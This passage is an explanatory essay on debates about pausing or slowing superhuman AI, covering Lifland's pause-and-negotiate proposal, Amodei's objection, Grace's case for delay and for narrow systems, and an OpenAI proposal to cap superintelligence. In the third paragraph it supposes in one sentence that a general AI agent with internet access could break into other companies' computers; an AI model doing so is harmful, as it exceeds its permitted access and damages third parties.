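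Even people who want a much longer delay mostly expect someone to build superhuman AI in the end. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI before democracies do.

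Grace also expects any halt to end eventually, but she thinks extra time could change the outcome. Researchers could make more progress on safety, governments that can't cooperate today might be able to in a few years, and public opinion could turn against AI and bring further delays. The ban on strep A trials lasted about thirty years, but almost no one has pursued human cloning even now. If enough people came to see superhuman AI as they see cloning, the delays could continue indefinitely.

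Restraint could also change which systems companies build, because safety rules are likely to slow general systems more than narrow ones. A general agent with internet access can break into other companies' computers, but a program that assigns jobs to machines in a data centre can't. Grace suggests that narrow systems, in fields such as medicine, could provide many of the benefits people hope for from general AI, though she notes that others disagree. If she is right, customers would lose less by waiting for general systems, and companies would have less reason to fight the rules.

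The most direct attempt to limit AI's abilities came from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. UA.News reports that a few hours after Amodei's second essay, they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. AI could still outperform people within those limits. To enforce them, a regulator would have to measure how far a general system is ahead of people, and researchers still disagree about how to do that for a single task like translation.
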